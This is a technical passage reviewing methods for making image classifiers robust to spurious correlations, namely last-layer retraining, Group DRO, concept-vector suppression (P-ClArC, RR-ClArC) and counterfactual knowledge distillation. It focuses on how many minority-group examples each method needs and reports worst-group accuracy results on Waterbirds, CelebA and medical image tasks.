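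To test the idea on photographs, Chaudhuri and colleagues took networks trained on the full Waterbirds and CelebA sets and refitted the last layer on balanced data. WGA rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about as large when they used only the four directions in which the features varied most, a setting closer to the low-dimensional theory. The features also had visible tails. These results fit the explanation but do not separate the effect of outliers from that of memorisation.

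### What the earlier layers already encode

Refitting one layer can work only if the earlier layers encode the core feature. They often do, even in a network that gets most minority images wrong. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images. Its WGA was 38.4% on the usual test images but 94% on images of the same birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

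That network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, which may be where its knowledge of birds came from. A test with coloured handwritten digits avoids this problem, because the network started from random weights. It had to sort the digits into five classes, and colour was the confounder:

| Share of images in which colour matches class | WGA, ordinary training | WGA after refitting the last layer |
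|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Ordinary training reached 94.5% when there was no correlation. So a network with zero accuracy in its worst group still encoded much of the difference between the digits, though less at the strongest correlations.

High accuracy after refitting the last layer can overstate what a network has learned about the core feature, because general-purpose features may be enough to classify easy shapes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images split into two halves. The top half showed the confounder, a 0 or a 1, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which was another digit, a garment or a vehicle. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then refitted its last layer to classify the bottom halves. It reached about 92% accuracy on digits and clothes but only 61.4% on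 vehicles.

Networks trained on the complete pictures did better than this in all three tasks when the confounder matched the label 95% or 99% of the time. At 100%, they were not clearly better on clothes or vehicles. A few exceptions in the training data can therefore affect what the earlier layers learn, as well as how the last layer is fitted.

The size of the whole training set also matters. On Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images, DFR reached a WGA of 92.9% when the network was pretrained on ImageNet and 53.9% when it started from random weights. On CelebA, with 162,770 images, the figures were 88.3% and 85.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the difference to Waterbirds being too small for a network to learn good features from scratch.

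Refitting the last layer, even on a very large balanced set, cannot make up for features that the earlier layers represent poorly. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to rely on texture more than on shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard network followed shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Refitting its last layer on 1.2 million images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

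This suggests an answer to how many minority images a method needs: fewer if they have to train only a small part of the network. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different parts of a network on balanced validation sets, which for Waterbirds had about 500 images in total:

| Part retrained | WGA, Waterbirds | WGA, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
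| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers, from scratch | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The results in the last row change a great deal when training starts from ImageNet weights. Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network on the same balanced images gave 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. The 35.6% therefore mainly reflects how little a network can learn about birds from 500 images without pretraining.

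### Thirty-two images or 372

Delzer and Bender tested DFR and Group DRO with much smaller minority groups. In most of their tasks, the balanced set for DFR has only 32 images, 8 per group. The balanced set is larger in their follicle task, where the classifier must tell primordial ovarian follicles from growing ones in a dataset of 1,507 microscope images. The core feature is the number of cell layers around the follicle, and the confounder is the follicle's size. The smallest group, small growing follicles, has 117 images. With 80% of them in the training set, the balanced set has 93 images per group, or 372 in total. That is almost twelve times as many as in the other tasks, although the whole dataset is only one and a half times as large.

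Eight images may be too few to represent a group. If one in ten faces in a minority group is in profile, a random sample of 8 has a 43% chance of containing no profiles, while a sample of 93 has a chance below 0.01%. The mean of a feature over 8 images also typically differs from the group's true mean by about 35% of the feature's standard deviation, compared with 10% over 93 images.

The last layer of a ResNet-18, the network in these experiments, receives 512 features. With only 32 or 372 images, there are fewer images than features, so a linear layer can usually fit them perfectly, even with random labels. The penalty on the weights then strongly influences which solution the method finds. On Waterbirds, where Kirichenko and colleagues had about 500 images for 2,048 features, removing the penalty lowered WGA from 92.9% to 87.7%. Choosing the strength of the penalty requires minority images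 for validation, and most of Delzer and Bender's tasks have only two such images per minority group.

The follicle task does not isolate the effect of the larger count, because its correlation is also weaker. Size matches the label in 82% of its images, compared with 98% in the symmetric versions of the other tasks.

Having few minority images causes a different problem for Group DRO. Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already gone through ordinary training. Most of these networks fitted every training image. A fitted image contributes little gradient because the network gives the wrong label almost no probability. If that probability is 0.1%, raising a minority group's share of the weight from 1% to 25% makes the gradient from each of its images 25 times as large, but that is still only a twentieth of the gradient from an image with an ordinary weight and a 50% probability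 on the wrong label.

The group weights may not even move that far, because they depend on differences in loss, and all the losses are close to zero. The term C/√n_g does shift weight towards the minority groups, but it doesn't depend on the network's weights, so by itself it provides no gradient for training the network. Weight decay can restore a training signal by shrinking the network's weights, which makes the predictions less confident and raises the losses. The network then has to fit the minority images again, and Group DRO depends on weight decay being strong enough to make memorising them harder than using the core feature.

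Delzer and Bender say that earlier successes with these methods came from training sets with several hundred images in each minority group, but the smallest group in Waterbirds has only 56. The earlier experiments usually started from ImageNet weights, however, while Delzer and Bender's networks started from random ones, so their methods had to work with weaker features as well as only 8 minority images.

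### Choosing which images to keep

Undersampling requires group labels, which are often unavailable. An alternative is to use a measure of each image's difficulty to select a coreset, a small subset meant to stand in for the full training set. If minority images are harder to learn, keeping the hardest images should also weaken the spurious correlation.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten image and text datasets. One of their difficulty scores, EL2N, is the distance between a preliminary network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. These are the WGAs on four of the image datasets when they kept 40% of the training set:

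| Dataset | Random images | Equal groups | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| MetaShift (misleading backgrounds) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| CelebA hair colour | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

On the first three datasets, training on the hardest images gave a better classifier than training on a random subset of the same size. This shows that the choice of images matters, but not that training on a subset can work better than training on the full dataset. The evidence for the second claim comes from subsets balanced with group labels, such as the 3.4% of CelebA.

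The ranking reverses on CelebA. This may be because difficulty scores also pick out mislabelled images, so keeping the hardest images would increase the share with wrong labels. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent.

Selection can also strengthen the spurious correlation. Dharmasiri and colleagues divide how often a cue value occurs among images with a given label by how often it occurs overall, and use the largest such ratio across all labels and cue values as their measure of bias. In the symmetric smile task this would be 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. On a dataset of cars with misleading objects nearby, a random 10% of the images had a bias of 1.92. The hardest 10% by EL2N had a bias of 1.54 and the easiest 10% had 2.0, because easy images tend to fit the spurious correlation.

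Scores based on where an image falls among a pretrained network's features affected bias less. On Waterbirds, 10% subsets chosen by one such score had a bias between 1.89 and 2.00, depending on which part of the ranking the researchers kept, compared with 1.87 for random images. These scores are less likely to make the bias much worse, but they are little help in finding the minority images.

Selecting the hardest images gave the least biased subsets at every size, but the resulting classifiers had a higher WGA than those trained on random images only when the subset exceeded about 10% of the data on Waterbirds and 40% on MetaShift. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues fixed the number of images from each group and varied only their difficulty. On Waterbirds, the hardest images of each group gave a lower WGA than random ones. Minority images that are unusual or mislabelled therefore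 help less than typical ones, and a count alone overstates their value. Leaving out the hardest 3% of all images before selecting helped on Waterbirds when the subset was only 2% or 5% of the data.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* also selects a subset, keeping 10% of the images. The possible benefit of such a selection depends on the size of the original set. If 2% of the images are minority images, the least biased tenth of a 1,000-image set contains all 20 of them and 80 majority images. The least biased tenth of a 100,000-image set contains 2,000 minority and 8,000 majority images. The confounder matches the label in 80% of the images in both subsets, but each of the two minority groups has 10 images in the smaller subset and 1,000 in the larger one.

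## How few examples are enough to find and suppress the confounder inside the network?

Suppression methods need minority images only to locate the watermark's opacity in the network's activations, whereas reweighting uses them to teach the network what a smile looks like. Eight images might be enough to locate the opacity, depending on how much images within a group vary and whether those eight have been identified.

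### A direction that stands for the confounder

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the space of these lists that points from images without some feature to images with it. To find one for the watermark, take the smiling faces in the smile task's training set, of which 392 have a solid watermark and 8 a faint one. Record each face's activations a and its confounder label q, which is 1 for solid and 0 for faint. The direction is

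v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version, the pattern-based CAV. With yes-or-no labels, it equals the mean activation of the 392 faces minus the mean activation of the 8. All the faces must come from one class, because solid watermarks are correlated with smiles across the two classes, and the difference between the means would otherwise reflect the mouth as well as the watermark.

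Earlier CAVs used the weights of a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. These weights can separate the sets well but still point in the wrong direction, because they also adjust to cancel unrelated variation. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) tested this in *From Hope to Safety* by adding a confounder to images and measuring how the activations moved. Directions from the covariance formula had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the average movement, where 1 means the same direction, while those from fitted linear models stayed below 0.6.

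### Where the number of images enters

A different sample of faces would give a somewhat different direction. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, derive the covariance of the difference between the means:

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of images in the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how activations vary within each. If activations vary similarly in both sets, the 8 faint-watermark faces account for 98% of the error variance and the other 392 for 2%.

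An example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that faces typically lie three times as far from the mean of their own set as the two means lie from each other. Relative to the squared distance between the means, the squared error is then

e = 9 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

In a layer with many activations, most of this error is at right angles to the true direction. The estimated direction therefore has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + e) with the true one, and removing it from the activations leaves a share √(e/(1 + e)) of the confounder's signal. With 80% of the images used for training, the three ways to grow the set give:

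| Dataset | Smiling faces, solid and faint | Cosine with true direction | Confounder signal left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 392 and 8 | 0.68 | 73% |
| 10,000, same proportions | 3,920 and 80 | 0.95 | 32% |
| 100,000, same proportions | 39,200 and 800 | 0.99 | 11% |
| 10,000, majority images added | 3,992 and 8 | 0.69 | 73% |
| 1,180, minority images added | 392 and 80 | 0.94 | 35% |

The factor of three is an assumption. If faces lay no further from their own mean than the means lie from each other, 8 images would give a cosine of 0.94. Eight images can therefore be enough for a confounder that stands out clearly in some layer.

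Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N. They recommend making N as large as the computing budget allows when the CAV will be used to correct a bias. However, N counts only the random comparison images, while the set of images that show the concept stays fixed. In the smile task, the 392 comparison images already contribute almost no error, so the gain has to come from the scarce images that show the concept.

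In the lopsided versions of the tasks, the direction can be estimated from more than 8 images, because the evenly divided class has 200 training images of each kind. With that many images, the cosine in the example above would be 0.96. Delzer and Bender searched over both classes for the best direction, but did not find that correction methods worked systematically better on the lopsided versions. So an imprecise direction was probably not the only obstacle, although the uncorrected networks also had less room for improvement on those versions.

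### Projecting the direction out

P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) adds a step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations a with

a − v vᵀ(a − z)

where v now has length one and z is the mean activation of the images without the confounder. The product vᵀ(a − z) measures how far an image lies from z along v, and the formula subtracts exactly that amount. Every image then has the same value along v, so the later layers can no longer use it to tell images apart.

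Delzer and Bender then fine-tuned the later layers. They kept the earlier layers frozen because those could otherwise learn to encode the watermark in a new direction. Computing the watermark's original direction took seconds, and fine-tuning usually took one or two minutes.

The method assumes that all other features lie at right angles to the confounder's direction, v. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues say in *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) that this assumption rarely holds in practice. If the core feature's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with v, the projection leaves 87% of that feature's signal, and at 0.9 it leaves 44%. More images do not reduce this loss, because it occurs even when v is exactly right.

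A small sample adds chance correlations between the confounder and other features. If most of the 8 faint-watermark faces happen to have slight smiles, the difference between the means will include mouth shape. Bareeva and colleagues compared directions computed from ordinary images with directions computed from pairs of copies that differed only in the confounder. Using pairs cancels most other differences. For a reflection on skin images, the cosine similarity between the direction and the actual change in activations was 0.47 with ordinary images and 0.62 with pairs. For a green box in synthetic pictures of birds, the values were 0.56 and 0.82. The comparison somewhat favours the pairs, because the researchers measured the actual change on pairs of the same kind.

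Their remedy is to project only when necessary, for example when the network predicts a class that the confounder affects, or when a detector finds the confounder in the image. A network that relies on hurdles to recognise horses may encode hurdles much as it encodes stripes, so suppressing hurdles everywhere could make zebras harder to recognise. Projecting selectively limits this damage, but a detector also needs examples to learn from. The remedy works better for confounders that are either present or absent than for a watermark that appears in every picture at varying opacity.

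### Penalising sensitivity to the direction

RR-ClArC (right reason class artifact compensation), the method of Dreyer and colleagues, leaves the activations alone and changes how the later layers respond to them. It fine-tunes those layers to minimise

classification loss + λ × (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

f(a) is the list of class scores that the later layers compute from the activations, and m contains one weight per class. The gradient ∇ₐ gives the change in the weighted score for a small increase in each activation. Its product with v gives the change for a small step along the confounder's direction, and squaring it penalises both increases and decreases. Setting a class's weight to zero exempts that class from the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues found that drawing the weights at random from −1 and 1 for each image worked better than setting them all to 1.

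Unlike Group DRO, this penalty still provides a training signal when a network already fits every training image, because the class scores can change steeply along v. Majority images contribute to the penalty as much as minority images do, so the method needs the 8 minority images mainly to find v. If v is wrong, the later layers can satisfy the penalty while remaining sensitive to the watermark.

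The penalty also makes the method harder to tune. Dreyer and colleagues fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the data), while Delzer and Bender sometimes needed more than 200. They searched values of λ from 0.1 to 10 million and found that small changes in the settings could change accuracy drastically. RR-ClArC still usually came second in their comparison, ahead of P-ClArC.

### Searching for the layer

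Both methods require choosing a layer in which to look for the confounder. Pahde and colleagues expect simple features such as colours to appear in early layers and more abstract ones closer to the output. Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC at 13 positions in a ResNet-18, from the input image to just before the final layer.

The Squares task uses synthetic pictures of a small red square, where the label depends on the square's brightness and the confounder is the background's brightness. As expected, projecting right after the first layer worked best in both the symmetric and asymmetric versions.

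In the hair-colour task, the deepest positions were among the worst, even though gender combines many facial features and should therefore suit a deep layer. The best position was 4 in the symmetric version and 6 in the lopsided one, although the photographs came from the same collection. Projecting at position 1 lowered AGA in the symmetric version and raised it slightly in the lopsided one.

Choosing the layer therefore requires a search, even when the confounder is known. The search has to compare candidate layers on minority validation images, and most of these tasks have two such images per group.

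Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, avoid searching the network for the confounder by working on the input. They describe each image as a sum of small patterns from a dictionary and remove the patterns that carry the confounder. A dictionary learned from few images can overfit, but one made of mathematically defined patterns needs no training images. Such a predefined dictionary is less efficient, however. On handwritten digits, theirs had almost twice the reconstruction error of a learned one, despite having over 12 times as many patterns.

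### Finding the groups when nobody has labelled them

All of this assumes that someone knows which images contain the confounder. When nobody does, Delzer and Bender use spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by how the network reached its decision:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image. Starting from the network's output, a procedure called layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score among the neurons of the previous layer according to their contributions, and repeats this back to the pixels or to a chosen hidden layer.
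2. Build a similarity graph. Connect each heatmap h to its nearest neighbours, and give the link between heatmaps i and j the weight exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. All other pairs get zero.
3. Put the weights in a matrix S and each image's total weight on the diagonal of a matrix D. Compute the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S that have the smallest eigenvalues. If the graph consists of two unconnected parts, these eigenvectors are constant within each part, so a few numbers per image separate the two.
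4. Cluster the images by these numbers, then inspect the clusters to decide which value of the confounder each one represents.

SpRAy works well when the groups are large and distinct. In a set of handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, the red and white digits formed two clear clusters. The minority groups of a small training set were much harder to find. For each minority group SpRAy found, this table gives the share of images that belonged there, with training and validation images combined. The tissue task is to detect breast cancer in microscope images, and the confounder is the difference in colour cast between images from two hospitals.

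| Task | True size of minority groups | Size found | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 100% and 81.8% |
| Squares, lopsided | 10 | 9 | 100% |
| Smile, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 20.0% and 58.3% |
| Smile, lopsided | 10 | no usable labels | – |
| Tissue, symmetric | 10 and 10 | none and 11 | – and 72.7% |
| Tissue, lopsided | 10 | 11 | 81.8% |
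| Hair colour, both versions | 10 in each | no usable labels | – |

In the worst case, SpRAy labelled 30 unsmiling faces as having a solid watermark, and only 6 of them did.

Tiny groups are hard to cluster. In a group of ten images, each has only nine others to link to, so a graph that links every image to its ten nearest neighbours must connect each of the ten to the majority. If the ten also differ a lot from one another, even more of their links will go to the majority. Common clustering algorithms also work poorly when group sizes are this unequal. Delzer and Bender almost never got usable labels from them, so they drew two-dimensional maps of the images and outlined the clusters by hand.

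In a small sample, other features can also correlate with the label by chance. The tissue images that had a black bar across them were all in the same class, and SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. In the hair-colour task, it grouped images by background colour.

Larger groups would not guarantee accurate labels. In the lopsided tissue task, one class had 250 images from each hospital, yet only 71.3% and 64.5% of the labels in the two groups were right. On the follicle images, where both minority groups have more than 100 images, the figures were 76.1% and 63.4%. The colour cast is often subtle, and many follicles are close to the boundary between small and large. Delzer and Bender also knew which confounder they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters.

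### How much wrong labels matter

Random label errors do less harm to a CAV when there are more images. They shorten the expected difference between the two means without changing its direction. With the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy found, the expected difference is 19% of its true length, and the example with the factor of three gives a cosine of 0.32, compared with 0.72 for correct labels. With a hundred times as many images and the same error rates, the cosine would be 0.96. Errors that follow a pattern, such as mistaking a black bar for a colour cast, would change the direction, and more data would not correct that.

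The effect was smaller than this example suggests. On the symmetric smile task, P-ClArC reached an AGA of 64.6% with SpRAy's labels and 65.9% with the true ones, possibly because P-ClArC can use the smiling faces instead, where SpRAy labelled 7 of 12 correctly.

Inferring groups can work well on a medium-sized set when the correction tolerates errors. Kumar blurred the Waterbirds images and flagged each one for which the network's prediction changed. This test needs no group labels and only two predictions per image. It flagged 70.7% and 69.6% of the images in the two minority groups, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% in the majority groups. Because the majority groups are much larger, only 169 of the 462 flagged images (36.6%) were minority images.

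To rebalance the training data, Kumar divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampled all four groups equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. With the true groups it rose to 85.8%, so the flagged groups achieved 82% of that gain. Giving extra weight to some majority images evidently does little harm, but the evidence comes from one dataset and a single training run per method.

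Kumar attributes the changed answers to memorisation, but the blur itself could also explain them. Blurring removes fine detail and preserves coarse structure and colour, so the background may stay recognisable when the bird does not. The network would then rely on the background, which gives the wrong answer for minority images. If so, the test might miss a confounder that blurring removes.

If the same flagging rates applied to the smiling faces in the small training set, the method would flag about 6 of the 8 minority images and 14 to 29 majority images. Minority images would then make up 16% to 29% of those flagged, which is close to SpRAy's worst result. A larger training set with the same proportions would leave this share unchanged but provide many more correctly flagged images.

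Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, find minority images from their position among the network's features. They compute the mean of each class and flag an image if it lies closer to the mean of another class than to its own. In their model, this identifies the minority exactly when

(2p − 1) × B² > 1

where p is again the share of images in which the confounder matches the label, and B is the confounder's strength relative to the core feature. At p = 0.98, the confounder has to be only about 2% stronger than the core feature, but at p = 0.82, the share in the follicle task, it has to be 25% stronger. The condition does not involve the number of images, and majority images help to estimate the class means. The next step does depend on the minority count, because Li and colleagues then average the flagged and unflagged images of each class with equal weight to estimate where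 the class would lie without the spurious correlation. With 8 minority images, half of that estimate rests on whichever of the 8 the method has found.

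## How do methods that generate counterexamples work, and what do they need from the data?

Reweighting can only use the minority images already in the training set, and suppression methods need some of them to locate the confounder. Generation methods create new minority images. A leading example is Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), introduced in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023). The researchers developed it while trying to automate the counting of ovarian follicles in rats. Heatmaps of their follicle detector did not show how it distinguished growing follicles from primordial ones. They then trained a classifier on the same follicles and generated counterfactuals for it, which changed the size of the follicles. A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network relies on, so it is poorly suited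 to revealing a confounder like size.

### One photograph, step by step

One example is a photograph of a blond woman from a version of the hair-colour task in which 98% of blond people are women and 98% of dark-haired people are men.

1. The classifier labels the photograph "blond", so the target answer is "not blond".
2. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones, helps to alter the photograph in small steps until the classifier changes its answer.
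3. A teacher, either a person or another network, decides whether the hair is still blond.
4. If it is, the classifier changed its answer for some reason other than hair colour. The new picture, perhaps of a blond man, is a counterexample and joins the training set with the old label, "blond". If the hair is now dark, the picture is a true counterfactual and CFKD discards it.
5. After doing the same with the other photographs, the researchers retrain the classifier on the original and added pictures together.
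6. They also generate counterfactuals for the validation images and compute the share that the teacher accepts as true. This share is the feedback accuracy. After a set number of rounds, they keep the classifier with the highest feedback accuracy.

Published versions differ on step 4. The 2023 version added both counterexamples and true counterfactuals, the latter with their new label. Bender and colleagues describe the same rule in their 2025 text, but their printed algorithm adds only counterexamples, as do Delzer and Bender.

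Feedback accuracy replaces validation accuracy, which favours classifiers that use the confounder. Measuring feedback accuracy requires no group labels or minority images. With 200 validation images, its sampling error is at most about 3.5 percentage points, far less than when accuracy is measured on a minority group of two images. However, a classifier with high feedback accuracy may still use the confounder. For example, if the generator changes hair and gender together, the teacher accepts the picture as a true counterfactual, even though the classifier may have needed both changes to switch its prediction.

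The 2025 experiments include example counterfactuals from before and after correction. In the hair-colour task, the examples added or removed makeup before correction and changed the hair afterward. In the smile task, they changed the watermark before correction and the mouth afterward, and in the follicle task, they changed the follicle's size before correction and its inner cells afterward.

### Why the new pictures fall in the minority groups

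The blond woman belongs to a majority group. Where her altered picture falls depends on what the generator changes:

| Change | Result | Group | What CFKD does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Blond man | Minority | Adds it as "blond" |
| Hair only | Dark-haired woman | Minority | Discards it |
| Both | Dark-haired man | Majority | Discards it |

Delzer and Bender discard true counterfactuals because these usually fall in majority groups and would add to the imbalance. They fall there because a classifier that relies mainly on gender rarely changes its answer when only the hair changes. Once the classifier starts to rely on hair, the reason for discarding them weakens, and CFKD may discard useful pictures of dark-haired women.

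Suppose that a share s of the training images each yield one counterexample in which only the confounder changes. The correlation between confounder and label then falls from 2p − 1 to

(2p − 1) × (1 − s)/(1 + s)

In the smile task's 800 training images, s = 0.5 would raise each minority group from 8 images to 204 and lower the correlation from 0.96 to 0.32. At s = 1, all four groups would have 400 images and the correlation would be zero. CFKD can work even when the training set has no minority images to begin with, whereas Group DRO and DFR cannot.

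Reweighting can also balance the groups by giving each of the 8 minority faces 49 times the weight of a majority face. But the network still has only 8 minority faces to learn from, while CFKD could add as many as 392 different ones.

Counterexamples also provide a stronger training signal than minority images that the network has memorised. The 2023 version altered each image until the classifier gave the target label a probability of 0.8, because images at the decision boundary would barely change the classifier. That target label is wrong for a counterexample, so under the usual loss the counterexample's gradient is about 800 times that of a memorised image whose wrong label has a probability of 0.001.

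The counterexamples resemble majority images in everything the generator doesn't change. If real blond men differ from blond women in other ways, such as hair length, the counterexamples may not include those differences.

### How the generator changes a picture

The simplest way to change a classifier's prediction is to adjust the pixels in whichever direction lowers its score for the current label. This tends to produce an adversarial example, an image with changes that are too faint to see and that exploit quirks of one network. Training on such images gives the classifier no information about features like watermarks or gender.

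CFKD's current generator, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE), is designed to avoid this. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, build each counterfactual by repeating the update

z ← z − γ × ∇(f̂ ∘ d ∘ … ∘ d)(z + ε)

Here z is the current picture, ε is added noise, d is one denoising step of the diffusion model and γ is the step size. Computing the gradient through the denoising steps favours changes that keep the picture realistic. The function f̂ is a copy of the classifier, trained to give similar outputs but respond more smoothly to changes in the picture, which keeps the search from getting stuck on small irregularities in the original network.

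After each update, SCE restores the original pixels in some regions, so that only a few parts of the image change. When it makes another counterfactual from the same image, it blocks changes it has already used. If the first counterfactual removed the watermark, the next has to change something else.

To test these parts, the researchers removed them one at a time and ran CFKD on the Squares task. They measured gain, the share of the classifier's errors that the correction removes. The full version had a gain of 93.4%.

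| Part removed | Gain |
|---|---|
| Denoising steps in the gradient | 32.8% |
| Smoothed copy of the classifier | 0.0% |
| Restoring unchanged regions | 68.7% |
| Blocking repeated changes | 89.9% |

Without the smoothed copy, only 2% of attempts changed the classifier's answer. Blocking repeated changes mattered least, perhaps because Squares has only one confounder to find.

They also checked whether counterfactuals that changed the classifier's answer also changed the answer of a separately trained copy. On the smile task, an older generator called DiME changed the classifier's answer in 88.5% of attempts, but only 12.4% of those images also changed the copy's answer. SCE changed the classifier's answer in 94.0% of attempts, and 100% of those images also changed the copy's answer.

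The 2025 CFKD study compared four generators at 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96. These are the AGAs after correction:

| Task | Uncorrected | SCE | FastDiME | DiME | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 94.5% | 88.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Smile | 51.4% | 79.6% | 60.6% | 62.1% | 79.4% |
| Tissue | 55.3% | 78.7% | 50.8% | 48.4% | 55.3% |

Only SCE helped on all three tasks, and two of the other methods made the classifier worse on the tissue task. Bender and colleagues say that the older generators may fail to converge, favour features that cover few pixels, or produce too little variety. Generators can also turn blond women into dark-haired men and vice versa, which swaps one majority group for the other and leaves the imbalance unchanged.

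The ranking of the older generators is less certain than it appears in the table. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) ran the Squares comparison with four random seeds in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. SCE again came first, with an average gain of 90.6%, but DiME, which had no effect in the table, reached 69.1%. ACE averaged 38.8% with an equally large standard deviation, which would be consistent with two of its four runs failing completely. ACE's near-tie with SCE on the smile task is also doubtful, because the SCE paper reports gains on that task of 37.8% for ACE and 69.6% for SCE.

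### What the teacher contributes

In most CFKD experiments, the teacher is an oracle, a network trained on additional data without the spurious correlation. If the oracle and the classifier agree on the altered picture's label, CFKD discards the picture. Otherwise, it adds the picture to the training set with the original label.

Bender and colleagues compared the oracle with three other teachers on Squares, using one round of CFKD:

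- A person looked at each pair of pictures and chose whether to keep the new one.
- A mask teacher knew which pixels belonged to the core feature and checked whether most of the change lay inside or outside that area.
- A random teacher kept each picture with a probability of one half.

The oracle improved the classifier most, and the person and the mask also helped. The random teacher reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. A mask would not help with a confounder that covers the same pixels as the core feature, such as a colour cast.

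The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not just from more varied data. The experiment supports this, but it used a correlation of 0.6, much weaker than the 0.96 in most of their tests. A random teacher does harm when it accepts a true counterfactual, because the picture then carries the wrong label. With a weaker correlation, the classifier probably relies more on the core feature, so more of its counterfactuals are true. At 0.96, accepting pictures at random might therefore do less harm.

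The use of an oracle also makes the results harder to interpret. Bender and colleagues noted in 2023 that anyone who had the data to train an oracle should train the classifier on that data instead, so the oracle is best seen as a stand-in for a reliable expert. The classifier may also learn more from the oracle than to ignore one confounder, since CFKD still improved accuracy when the known confounder was uncorrelated with the label.

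### How the requirements change with size

CFKD needs a generator, a teacher's decisions and a great deal of computation. More data should improve only the generator of the three. Every generator in the 2026 comparison required a generative model trained on the dataset being tested. For the tissue task, a decoder trained from scratch on 1,000 images did not produce usable pictures, so the researchers adapted one pretrained on other microscope images. This is the most direct evidence that a small dataset can limit the generator, but it covers only one kind of image.

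The generator's training data can also contain the spurious correlation. A diffusion model trained on hardly any pictures of blond men has to combine blond hair and a man's face largely from separate examples. Combining features should be easier when one is a watermark in a fixed corner than when one is gender, which affects the whole face. On the tissue task, SCE's AGA in the table corresponds to a gain of 52%. In the 2026 experiments, where the minority groups were empty, its gain was 22%. A few real minority images may therefore help SCE, although the experiments also differed in other settings.

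The teacher's work grows with the number of counterfactuals. At five seconds per decision, 1,000 take about 1.4 hours and 100,000 take about 139 hours. The 2023 paper proposed reducing this work by arranging counterfactuals on a map by what changed, so that an expert can draw boxes around whole clusters of invalid ones.

Computation is the biggest obstacle at large sizes. SCE generates about 0.02 counterfactuals per second on one A100, a powerful graphics processor. The 2026 paper introduces a faster generator called DiDAE. It uses a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, to turn a picture into a list of features. It then moves this list along one direction, such as from female to male, as far as the most extreme value in the validation images, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. There is no step-by-step search. At the measured speeds, making one counterfactual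 per image would take roughly:

| Generator and task | 1,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| SCE, all three tasks | 14 hours | 58 days |
| DiDAE, Squares | 21 seconds | 35 minutes |
| DiDAE, hair colour | 70 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| DiDAE, tissue | 48 minutes | 3.3 days |

DiDAE's counterfactuals were less useful than SCE's on Squares (a gain of 77.0% against 90.6%) but more useful on hair colour (35.5% against 23.4%). On the tissue task, DiDAE's gain averaged 35.0% over four runs that varied widely, compared with 22.2% in SCE's single run.

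A teacher can also judge each of DiDAE's directions once, instead of every picture. On Squares this worked as well as an oracle that checked each picture (80.1% against 79.2%). On hair colour the gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions separated the features less cleanly. The researchers found those directions using CelebA's labels for hair colour and gender, so in that experiment the confounder was already labelled. On Squares, directions found without labels did almost as well as those found with labels.

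Nobody has to make a counterfactual for every image. The 2026 experiments generated 800 for training and 200 for validation. But a fixed number changes a large training set much less than a small one. This is what 800 counterexamples would do if they all came from majority images:

| Training images | Minority images before | Minority images after | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 16 | 816 | −0.02 |
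| 8,000 | 160 | 960 | 0.78 |
| 80,000 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0.94 |

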